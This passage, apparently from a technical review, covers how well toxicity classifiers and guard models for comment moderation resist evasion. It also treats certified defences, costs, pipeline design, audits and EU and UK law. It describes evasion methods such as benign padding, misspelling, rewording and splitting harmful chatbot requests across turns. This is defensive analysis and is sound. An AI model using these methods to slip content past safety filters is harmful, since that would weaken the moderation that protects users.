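Averaging is common despite its weakness. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes splitting long documents into pieces of 2,000 or 5,000 characters and taking a weighted average of their Perspective scores. If the 501-character limit applied at the time, Perspective scored at most a quarter of each full piece. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) splits sentences to handle negation and weights each part by its share of the words. A three-word insult in a 30-word text counts for a tenth of the score,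 so padding would defeat this method very easily. Perspective can also score each sentence separately, according to *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), but researchers usually use only the score for the whole text.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses the maximum window score to find toxic comments in peer reviews. Its BERT-type classifier scores windows of 510 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one. Neighbouring windows overlap, so any passage of up to 254 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. A text of 1,000 tokens needs three runs of the model instead of one. This solves truncation, but 500 friendly tokens in the same window can still dilute a short insult's effect on the score.

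Smaller segments leave less room for filler but also remove context. Consider, for example, the comment "'You are an idiot.' That is what he wrote to my sister. I have reported him." If the software scores each sentence separately and uses the highest score, the quotation's 0.95 gets the whole comment flagged as abuse, because the model scores the quotation without the sentences that show the comment is reporting abuse. Even with the full text, Baszta was right about only 48% to 61% of the counter-speech that quotes or refers to hate in the Polish version of HateCheck.

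Scoring each sentence together with its neighbours would restore some context but let filler back in. Writers can also defeat splitting at full stops by leaving them out. Splitting would not have isolated the nine positive words in the one-phrase tests, because they did not form a separate sentence. Fixed-length windows do not depend on full stops, but short ones may cut an insult in half.

False alarms also multiply with the number of segments. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $m$ harmless segments is

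$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q=1\%$, this is 5% for five segments, 18% for 20 and 39% for 50. Errors within one comment tend to occur together, so the real increase is probably smaller. But if errors were independent, a site would have to reduce $q$ to 0.05% to keep the rate for a 20-sentence comment at 1%. That requires a higher threshold for each segment, which lets more mild insults through.

### Guarantees against added text

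None of these defences guarantees that an altered comment will still be caught. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a procedure for screening chatbot requests that offers such a guarantee within limits. It removes tokens from the end of a text one at a time, runs a harm filter on every shortened version, and flags the text if the filter flags any of them.

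If someone adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful text and the procedure removes up to $d$, one of the shortened versions is the original. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure is guaranteed to flag the padded text, whatever the added words are.

With a fine-tuned DistilBERT as the filter, the procedure was certain to catch all 120 harmful test prompts with up to $d$ added tokens. It also passed at least 98% of safe prompts when $d$ was as high as 30. Kumar and colleagues attribute this low rate of false alarms over so many checks partly to their training data, which included shortened versions of safe prompts. When the filter was Llama 2, a general language model without such training, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as the number of checks grew.

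Long padding requires many checks. Fifteen cheerful sentences might come to 330 tokens, so the procedure would need up to 330 extra checks if the padding could only be at the end. If the padding could be one unbroken block anywhere in a text of 340 tokens, the procedure would need about 58,000 checks. Scattered words are even harder to cover, and covering just six took 28 seconds per prompt. In the simplest case, checking a random 30% of the versions still caught over 90% of adversarial prompts, but without the guarantee.

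Erase-and-check would also wrongly flag many quotations. Removing words from the end of "'You are an idiot' is what he told me, so I reported him" eventually leaves only the insult. This problem is less likely to arise with the chatbot prompts in the test, which were requests, than in a comment section.

### Guarantees against any small edit

Other certificates cover more kinds of change. A certified radius of $r$ for a text $x$ means that the classifier gives the same label to every text within $r$ edits of $x$. According to *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), many earlier certificates covered only replaced words, so inserting a single word voided them. The paper's own method covers any combination of added, deleted and replaced words. A misspelt word counts as one replacement. Spacing out the letters of "stupid" counts as six edits, because it replaces one word and adds five.

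The method deletes most of a text's words at random, classifies the remainder and repeats this many times. The label with the most votes wins. Suppose the software deletes each word with probability $p=0.9$, and a share $\mu=0.95$ of the thinned copies of a comment count as toxic. Now someone adds $k$ words. In a share $p^k$ of the new copies, all the added words disappear, which leaves the same mix of copies as before. Even if every other copy counts as harmless, the toxic share is at least

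$$\mu\,p^{k}$$

This is 0.505 for six added words, still a majority, but 0.454 for seven, so the guarantee covers at most six added words. For a mix of additions, deletions and replacements, Huang and colleagues' formula gives a radius of five in this example.

More certain votes would hardly raise the limit on added words. It would still be six with $\mu=1$, because $0.9^7$ is below one half, so the nine words added in the one-phrase tests would always exceed it. Deleting 95% of the words would raise the limit to 13 but leave the classifier with even less text.

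Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on news topics, film reviews, spam and two sets of unreliable news. The median radius was two words for news topics and film reviews, six for spam and one of the unreliable news sets, and eight for the other. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The tests used 1,000 thinned copies to classify each text and 4,000 more to estimate its radius. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

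Short insults would be a much harder case. At a deletion rate of 90%, "I hate you" loses all three words in 73% of the copies, so the classifier would mostly vote on empty texts. In a longer comment with one insulting word, that word would survive in 10% of the copies, so the vote would usually label the comment harmless.

*RS-Del* (2023), which introduced random deletion for detecting malicious software, allows a lower decision threshold for one class. A site could flag a comment when only 5% of its copies with random deletions look toxic, but it would then also flag a harmless comment if the classifier misjudged 5% of that comment's copies. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable, which could help with texts of different lengths.

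A certificate can also guarantee a wrong label, because a single edit can change what a text means. If "I hate you" is certified as toxic within a radius of one edit, the same label must apply to "I never hate you". Huang and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to single words explains why accuracy fell most on film reviews, where one "not" can reverse the verdict.

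## Do large language models remove the weakness?

A site could also replace the encoder with a large language model, which has learned far more about language and can follow written instructions. This seems to remove most of the problem with misspelt words. Long stretches of harmless text still make abuse harder to find, at least in the models tested so far. Most large language models also cost much more to run than an encoder.

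### Classifying from a written policy

Models such as GPT-6 and Llama are decoders. They produce text one token at a time, and each token's vector can include information only from the tokens before it. To classify a comment, the software writes a prompt containing the site's definition of toxicity, the comment and the permitted answers. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a number for how well it would fit as the next token. If "toxic" and "harmless" are single tokens with the numbers $z_t$ and $z_h$, the software can compare just those two:

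$$p=\frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t}+e^{z_h}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_t-z_h)}}$$

With $z_t=2$ and $z_h=0.5$, the toxicity score is 0.82. The score comes from the same sigmoid that a BERT classifier uses, but the site needs no labelled comments for training and can change its policy by editing the prompt. However, it may have less control over the threshold. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial services often return only the chosen answer, or a probability that is not comparable between versions.

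Editing the prompt doesn't reliably have the intended effect either. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran seven models on four hate speech datasets, with and without each dataset's definition of hate in the prompt. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. Agreement with the dataset's labels clearly rose in 8 of the 28 comparisons and clearly fell in another 8. A fall doesn't prove that the model ignored the definition, since the annotators may not have followed it closely.

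Most of the seven are "decision models", a recent type that scores each supplied answer and picks one instead of writing text. One of them, Laya, builds on the encoder ModernBERT, so encoders can also work from a written policy.

### Guard models

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe Llama Guard 2, which generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. It has 8 billion parameters, over 70 times as many as BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and 1,024 attention heads compared with BERT-base's 144.

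Guard models learn a list of harms that suits chatbots better than comment sections. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 guard models and general language models on eleven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech but not ordinary rudeness. The best systems of both types caught 93% to 96% of harmful texts, and the typical guard model was about five times as fast as the typical general model. The test left out borderline cases, which are common in real comments, so these detection rates are probably higher than a forum would see.

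In June 2026, Jeon and colleagues compared guard models with two Ettin encoders, which belong to the ModernBERT family, on judging chatbot answers rather than forum comments. The encoders trained on the majority verdicts of seven automatic judges for over 560,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The test set had 42,899 answers from four models to questions from two benchmarks that were not in the training data.

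| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general safety prompt | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILuminate prompt | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Both encoders beat both guard models on F1, but the best prompted model scored well above all four. It had an advantage because its prompt follows the rules of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that supplied most of the test questions. The reference labels are also doubtful because they came from the benchmarks and describe the question rather than the answer, so a judge could be marked wrong for rating a harmless refusal as safe.

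The encoders' advantage in speed was much larger. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the smaller encoder classified 244.8 answers per second and Llama Guard 4 classified 1.31. At the machine's price of $22.03 an hour, a million answers would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,670 with Llama Guard 4. The processors were a 2017 design, so these figures don't reflect current hardware.

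Jeon and colleagues also tested robustness to conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. The smaller encoder missed 31% of harmful answers to single prompts and 51% when the request was split into innocent-looking parts. The larger one missed 12% to 18% in every condition. They did not test misspellings or benign padding.

### Trained encoders and prompted models on comments

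For comments and posts, the better choice depends on whether the site has its own labelled data. Paschalides and colleagues compared language models with a DistilBERT model trained on each dataset. The table shows the macro-F1 scores. Each prompt included the dataset's definition.

| | Texts written to fool classifiers | Ordinary comments | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
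| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| Laya, based on ModernBERT | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same dataset | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | – |

On the ordinary comments, which came from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, the small trained model beat GPT-6 Sol by more than 10 points, probably because it had learned how that dataset's annotators label comments. But the same model's macro-F1 fell to 0.43 on the texts written to fool classifiers and to 0.27 on HateCheck. DistilBERT scored 0.845 on HateCheck after training on the texts written to fool classifiers, so well-chosen training data can make up for part of the difference in size.

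GPT-6 Sol also had trouble separating hate from other offensive language, labelling 42% of HateXplain's offensive but not hateful posts as hate. On the three-class task, it scored 0.604, below the 0.639 of a simple classifier that counts words and runs of characters.

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) found a similar pattern on three hate speech tasks. ModernBERT, trained on all the available labels, had macro-F1 scores of 0.70, 0.61 and 0.64, while GPT-5-chat scored 0.56, 0.51 and 0.58 from instructions alone. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-5-chat's scores on the first two tasks but lowered its score on the third to 0.40.

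A study of gaming chat also seems to favour the encoder, but its evidence is weaker. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on about 2,600 messages from Dota 2 players. DistilBERT correctly classified 94.3% of test messages from the same source, compared with 91.0% for GPT-4, which had no training on such messages. GPT-4 classified only 100 messages, so its true accuracy could be between about 84% and 95%. DistilBERT's accuracy fell to 80% on a second, smaller sample.

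A language model is a good starting point when there is no labeled data. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. Open models that run on one consumer graphics card caught 81% to 97% of harmful posts and correctly passed 91% to 100% of harmless ones, about the same as leading commercial models. A model that passes only 91% of harmless posts would still create a lot of work for moderators. On the hypothetical site, it would wrongly flag 83 of the 920 harmless comments, which is more than the site's 80 toxic comments.

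### Disguised spelling

Large language models also split "stuipd" into rare pieces. But their training text contains far more misspellings than the books and Wikipedia articles BERT learned from, often next to the correct word or in a sentence that makes the meaning obvious, so a large model has had many chances to learn what such pieces mean together. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that misspellings lower the accuracy of both small and large language models, but that larger ones lose less.

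HateCheck results give a rough estimate of the improvement on abuse, although Paschalides and colleagues report only one score for the whole test suite. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 of 0.976 means it made at most about 80 mistakes in 3,728 cases. Even if every mistake was a missed case of altered spelling, the model still caught about 680 of the 760 such cases, or 89%. In 2020, Perspective caught 76% of them and the two BERT models caught 57% and 47%. GPT-6 Sol may have seen HateCheck in training, but the difference is large, and it fits the finding by Fillies and colleagues that language models can often restore misspelt words.

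The weakness has shrunk most for the mild, familiar alterations in HateCheck. Large language models still have trouble with altered Chinese characters and with RedNote's sound-alike spellings. Understanding these requires knowing what a character looks or sounds like, which a model that receives only token numbers has to learn indirectly.

### Abuse in long inputs

Attention heads in a large language model also divide their weight among all the tokens they attend to, so harmless text can dilute an insult there too. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested this on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used sentences from three datasets, covering toxic Wikipedia comments, offensive tweets and hate speech, and first had the models judge each sentence separately.

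| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: recall | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Toxic comments: precision | 28% | 47% | 29% |
| Offensive tweets: recall | 89% | 77% | 84% |
| Offensive tweets: precision | 43% | 55% | 48% |
| Hate speech: recall | 89% | 71% | 90% |
| Hate speech: precision | 48% | 59% | 49% |

The models missed few toxic comments but raised many false alarms. The researchers then combined sentences into numbered lists and asked the models to identify the harmful ones by number. They fixed the number of harmful sentences at a value between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. They used 128 random lists for each setting.

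Recall fell in all three models as the lists grew. Precision also fell for Llama 3 but stayed about the same for the other two. Only the fall in recall is good evidence of dilution, because precision falls anyway when harmful sentences become rarer.

The share of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the true share of harmful ones, so they could evidently estimate how much abuse a list contained. But they became worse at identifying which sentences were harmful.

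In lists of about 1,500 tokens, the models also generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. They consistently found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

This task is harder than moderating a padded comment in one way and easier in others. Finding every harmful sentence is harder than deciding whether a text contains any. If a model has only a 50% chance of catching each of ten harmful sentences, and its errors are independent, it will still find at least one 99.9% of the time, though it has only one chance with a comment that contains a single insult. The task is easier in that the numbering already separated the sentences, and nobody had chosen the harmless ones to sound friendly. The three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the size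 of the effect may be quite different in newer ones.

### Speed and cost

The cost of a hosted language model depends on how many tokens it processes. In January 2026, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A prompt of 73 tokens with a one-token answer therefore cost about $192 per million requests. A moderation policy of 1,000 tokens would add $2,500 per million comments, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Models that reason before they answer cost more, because providers also charge for the reasoning.

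Valdes Gonzalez compared these costs with those of fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT models on ordinary rented processors. Sorting a million encyclopedia entries by type cost $7 to $11 with the encoders and $463 to $2,702 with the prompted models. The encoders were also slightly more accurate. The table includes his three other tasks, two on film reviews and one on news topics, and the figures for gaming chat and HateCheck.

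| System | Task | Cost per million texts | Median or average time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT | General classification, January 2026 | $5–$33 | 0.10–0.62 s |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General classification, January 2026 | $192–$2,702 | 0.33–1.43 s |
| DistilBERT | Gaming chat, 2025 | $5 | 0.10 s |
| GPT-4 | Gaming chat, 2025 | about $1,400 | 1.1 s |
| Jev | HateCheck, October 2026 | $33 | 0.34 s |
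| GPT-5.6 Luna | HateCheck, October 2026 | $120 | 0.84 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | HateCheck, October 2026 | $1,177 | 1.43 s |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the texts and prompts differ in length. The encoder figures are also based on busy servers and leave out the cost of labelling comments and retraining. Still, the cheapest options are now much closer in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna cost less in October than the cheapest prompted model had in January, and Jev cost no more than the most expensive encoder. GPT-6 Sol cost almost ten times as much as Luna for practically the same result on HateCheck.

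*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) also found that a cheap decision model performed close to 14 leading language models on a moderation task. The decision model had an AUC of 0.83, while the language models had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.905 and cost roughly 20 to 300 times as much. The test had only 56 items, too few to detect moderate differences in accuracy.

Whether the price matters depends on the volume of comments. For a site with a million comments a day, GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $44,000 a year and GPT-6 Sol about $430,000. Jigsaw reports almost two billion requests a day for Perspective. At that volume, Luna would cost about $240,000 a day, while an encoder at $5 per million requests would cost about $10,000 a day.

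### Missing tests on current models

There is less evidence on word replacement than on spelling. Becker and colleagues' results for OpenAI's newer moderation model suggest that the weakness to word replacement is shrinking but has not disappeared. There seem to be no comparable results for general models such as GPT-6 Sol from tests in which people checked that the altered comments were still abusive.

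Benign padding needs a new test as well. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared current language models with dedicated safety classifiers under many kinds of manipulation, including added irrelevant text, and found that robustness depended on the task, so a result for chatbot requests or emails can't replace one for insults in a comment section. Scoring 500 toxic comments in four versions (original, misspelt, reworded and padded) with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $2.40 at the October price, although paying people to check the altered versions would cost far more.

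## How should a moderation pipeline use these classifiers?

A site can combine a fast, cheap encoder with a slower, more expensive language model. The encoder can score every comment, the language model can check the doubtful ones, and people can decide the hardest cases. This saves money but relies heavily on the encoder, because a comment it scores low usually goes online without further checks.

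### The stages

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen say that major platforms and game publishers already combine word filters, classifiers and human review. They propose a similar pipeline for game chat, in which each stage decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the next. The percentages are the model's estimated probability that a message is toxic.

| Stage | Allows | Removes or flags |
|---|---|---|
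| Word filter | – | Messages that match a list |
| Fast classifier | Below 5% | Above 95% |
| Prompted language model | Below 10% | Above 90% |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | Below 5% | Above 95% |
| Language model with similar labelled examples | Below 5% | Above 80% |
| Human moderators | Everything else, case by case | Everything else, case by case |

They tested the models separately, but the pipeline as a whole remains a proposal.

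The pipeline should repair the text before the fast classifier scores it. It should also keep the original, because repair can garble a harmless comment and a moderator needs to see what the author wrote. Before scoring, it should split long comments so that no text exceeds the model's length limit. If the original and repaired versions get very different scores, a moderator should probably review the comment, though odd spelling alone doesn't prove abuse.

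The cut-off for allowing a comment matters as much as the one for removing it. In Berezin and colleagues' one-phrase test, nine friendly words lowered an insult's score to between 0.07 and 0.30 on three encoders. A pipeline with a single cut-off of 0.5 would allow the insult whichever of the three it used. If it allowed only comments scoring below 0.05, it would send the insult to the next stage instead. But one friendly sentence lowered a different classifier's score to 0.001, which no practical cut-off would catch.

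Discourse, a company that makes forum software, documents a simpler arrangement for its Perspective plugin. If a draft scores above a first threshold (the company suggests 0.85), the plugin prompts the author to confirm that they want to post it. If a published post scores above a second threshold, around 0.9, the plugin flags it for moderators but doesn't remove it. Forum owners can also have the plugin score old posts, but it stops checking new ones while this setting is on.

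Asking people to reconsider a flagged comment before they post it gives them a chance to calm down, and a false alarm delays them by only a few seconds. However, a determined abuser can use the prompt to check whether a draft has crossed the threshold, and reword it until the prompt no longer appears. A site that uses such prompts should therefore not treat a low score on the final version as strong evidence that the comment is harmless.

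### One million comments

Suppose a site receives one million comments, of which 1% are toxic. Its classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not toxic | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 27,800 flagged comments, 8,000 are toxic, so precision is about 29%. The classifier flags only one harmless comment in fifty, but there are 99 harmless comments for every toxic one, so most flags are false alarms. If the site removed every flagged comment automatically, it would remove about five harmless comments for every two toxic ones. Flags at this threshold are only reliable enough to select comments for a person or a better model to check.

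Now suppose that a tenth of the toxic comments are disguised and that recall on those is only 30%. The classifier catches 7,200 of the 9,000 ordinary toxic comments and 300 of the 1,000 disguised ones. It now misses 2,500 toxic comments instead of 2,000, and 700 of them are disguised. Disguised comments get through 70% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary toxic comments, but overall recall falls only from 80% to 75%, which may not look alarming on a dashboard.

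### Why a later stage cannot repair the first

If the first stage passes on a share $r_1$ of toxic comments and the later stages catch a share $r_2$ of those, the recall of the whole pipeline is

$$R=r_1\times r_2\le r_1$$

Even a perfect language model placed after this classifier could catch only the 7,500 toxic comments that reach it. In Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen's tests, for example, a fast classifier trained on Wikipedia comments caught 61% of toxic messages from Dota 2 players at its ordinary threshold. GPT-4 caught 91% in a smaller sample of the same chat, but if it received only the messages the fast classifier flagged, the two together could catch at most 61%.

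The remedy is for the first stage to pass more comments to the slower model. In the table below, the strict first stage is the classifier from the example with disguised comments. The lenient one has a lower threshold, which raises its recall to 95% on ordinary toxic comments and 60% on disguised ones, but it also passes on 10% of harmless comments. The slower model flags 90% of the toxic comments it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented.

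| | Strict first stage | Lenient first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments passed on | 7,500 | 9,150 |
| Harmless comments passed on | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Toxic comments flagged by the slower model | 6,750 | 8,235 |
| Harmless comments flagged by the slower model | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Overall recall | 68% | 82% |
| Precision | 77% | 45% |
| Moderators' time at 30 seconds per flag | 73 hours | 151 hours |

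In both cases, the slower model greatly improves precision but misses some of the toxic comments it receives. The lenient version catches about 1,500 more toxic comments than the strict one but takes twice as much of the moderators' time. The model's cost hardly matters. At the October 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna on HateCheck, checking the comments would cost about $3 with the strict first stage and $13 with the lenient one.

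### User reports and random audits

Readers can report abuse that the classifier missed. A reported comment should go to a moderator or a different model, because the first classifier would give the same text the same low score. But reports arrive only after somebody has read the comment, and many readers never report anything.

Retraining on moderators' decisions doesn't fix this weakness either. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest using decisions from the last stage to improve the earlier stages, but those decisions cover only comments that an earlier stage flagged as uncertain. A disguised insult that scored 0.01 never reaches a moderator, so the new training data won't include it.

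The site can find such comments with a random audit, in which people label a random sample of the comments it did not flag. In the example with disguised comments, 2,500 of the 972,700 unflagged comments are toxic, or about one in 389. An audit of 1,000 comments would find two or three on average, and about one audit in thirteen would find none. An audit of 10,000 would find about 26, but the site could then estimate recall only to between about 68% and 83%, a range too wide to reveal a fall from 80% to 75%.

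A second model narrows the audit's estimate without adding to the labelling time of about 83 hours. Suppose a language model checks all the unflagged comments, which would cost about $117 at Luna's price, and picks out 20,000 that include 2,000 of the 2,500 missed ones. If moderators label 2,000 of the 20,000 selected comments and 8,000 of the rest, the estimate narrows to between 71% and 79%.

Every audit has to include some comments chosen at random, whatever their scores, because successfully disguised comments may score close to zero. Concentrating on comments that scored just below the first classifier's threshold would save the $117 and work for borderline comments, but it could miss these disguises. Auditors should also label a sample of the comments that the software removed automatically, since otherwise only commenters' appeals would reveal mistaken removals.

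### Tests before launch

The most informative test compares the classifier's scores for toxic comments with its scores for altered versions of the same comments. The site takes several hundred of its own toxic comments and makes misspelt, reworded and padded versions of each. People should check that the altered versions are still abusive. The test also needs harmless comments with the same alterations, because a classifier trained on disguised abuse may have learned to treat the disguise itself as toxic.

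Sample size limits how finely the site can break down the results. With 500 altered comments and a recall of 30%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 50 comments for each of ten target groups, it is about 13 points per group, so only large differences would be visible. False alarms are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more data. To measure a 2% rate to within about a point, a site needs 500 harmless comments from each group or dialect. Measuring these rates separately is worthwhile because identity terms and dialect have caused many false alarms in the past.

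Each language needs its own test and probably its own threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. They also cite evidence that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A site using one threshold for all three languages would have missed abuse in Hindi and removed too much in German.

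For long inputs, a tester can place the same insult at the beginning, middle and end of harmless comments of different lengths, including some beyond the documented limit. If the score drops to that of the harmless text alone, the software is cutting off the insult. Talas and Hutchings found Perspective's limit of 501 characters with a test like this. The tester should also run the same comments through the complete pipeline, since a weakness in one stage may be harmless if the next stage catches the comment, but serious if no later stage receives it.

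### Monitoring after launch

A site should keep a fixed set of a few hundred labelled comments and score them again after every update. It should record the scores as well as the labels, because a label can stay the same while the classifier becomes less reliable. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an insult's score drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The insult is still flagged, but the same change in the logit $z$ would lower another comment's score from 0.90 to 0.68, and that comment would be published. Changes in number format can also shift scores without changing labels, so the site should run the same check when it moves to cheaper hardware.

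The fixed set also helps explain changes in the live figures. If the share of flagged comments drops and the fixed comments score lower too, the model or the software has changed. If the fixed comments keep their scores, the users' comments must have changed, either because people have become more polite or because they have learned to evade the filter. A random audit can show which.

This may be the only way to notice an update to an outside service. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes and announced updates only in a discussion group, which said it could not cover them all. The 2023 rescoring that roughly halved the number of prompts labelled toxic also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking.

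### The closure of Perspective

Many sites now have to replace their classifier anyway, because Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it is offering no direct help with migrating to another service. On its plugin page, Discourse recommends switching to its AI plugin, which uses a language model to sort posts according to each community's own rules.

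A site that switches classifiers needs to choose its threshold again. Even within Perspective, Discourse suggested a threshold of 0.9 for ordinary toxicity but as little as 0.7 for "severe toxicity", which is less sensitive to friendly swearing. While Perspective is still available, a site can score a labelled sample of its own comments with both Perspective and the new classifier, then choose the new threshold that gives the recall or number of flags it wants.

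The closure also affects research. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' April 2026 review, 83 mainly evaluated Perspective or compared other classifiers with it. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements in these papers. To preserve some of the record, the researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

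They recommend these uncalibrated scores only for historical comparison. Their review found that some researchers had trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to judge the results. A classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test. A site that trained a replacement on its old Perspective scores would have the same problem if it measured success by how closely the two agree, but it could avoid this by using labels from people.

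None of the obvious replacements solves all of these problems. Detoxify is open, so a site can keep using the same version, but it covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18 and was trained on Jigsaw's labels. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has a fixed list of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the model without changing the name that users call. Guard models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, so their results depend on how the policy is worded, and users seldom keep careful records of changes to the wording. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both exactly repeatable measurements and a clear definition of what it measures. A site can partly address this by running a downloadable model and recording the version, prompt and threshold behind every decision.

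### What EU and UK law require

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't oblige sites to use toxicity classifiers, and it doesn't forbid them to remove comments automatically. It regulates what they must disclose and how users can object. According to the official text from the Council of the EU, the main duties that affect automated moderation are these:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation tools in the terms of service, including algorithmic decisions and human review |
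| 15 | Report at least once a year on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate |
| 16 | Let people report illegal content, and tell them if software helped to decide on their report |
| 17 | Give users reasons for a restriction, including whether software detected the content or took the decision |
| 20 | Let users complain for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions |
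| 34–35 | For very large platforms, assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from moderation systems |
| 42 | For very large platforms, report every six months and give accuracy for each official EU language |

Articles 15 and 20 exempt small companies unless they run a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duty to give reasons applies when a site makes a comment harder to find, as well as when it removes one. Article 34 also requires very large platforms to consider deliberate manipulation of their service. This could plausibly include organised attempts to evade a text filter, though the article does not mention them.

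Article 15 uses the word "accuracy", but Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when one class is rare, and that the law doesn't specify which data or whose judgment to compare the decisions with. In the example of one million comments, a program that never flagged anything would be correct 99% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the classifier.

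The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system. Where possible, they should also describe how errors vary between demographic groups. However, the regulation asks for these figures "for automatically removed content", and a platform cannot calculate recall from removed content alone. It also needs an audit to estimate how much abuse it left online. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* similarly argues that counts of automated actions cannot reveal errors unless people judge the decisions.

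The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with 630 million individual decisions in a public EU database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. Platforms must submit decisions to the database without undue delay, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. The published figures are therefore not yet reliable enough to compare how well the platforms' classifiers work.

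In the UK, the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal content, provide ways to report it, handle complaints, keep records and take account of free expression and privacy. According to Ofcom, the regulator, these services must also take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious categories of illegal content and to limit how long it stays online. These duties apply to only part of what a toxicity classifier flags, because most rude comments are legal.

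Section 21 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives users a right to complain if a service takes down their content as illegal. They can also complain if automated detection removed their content or made it less visible in a way that the terms of service did not provide for. A site that uses a toxicity classifier should therefore describe it accurately in its terms of service. Ofcom can also recommend particular technologies in its codes. *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (Ofcom, May 2026) announced a recommendation to match known images by digital fingerprint, a method that compares files and does not judge the meaning of text.

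### Missed abuse and wrongful removal

There is evidence that large platforms make both kinds of mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). For the opposite mistake, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

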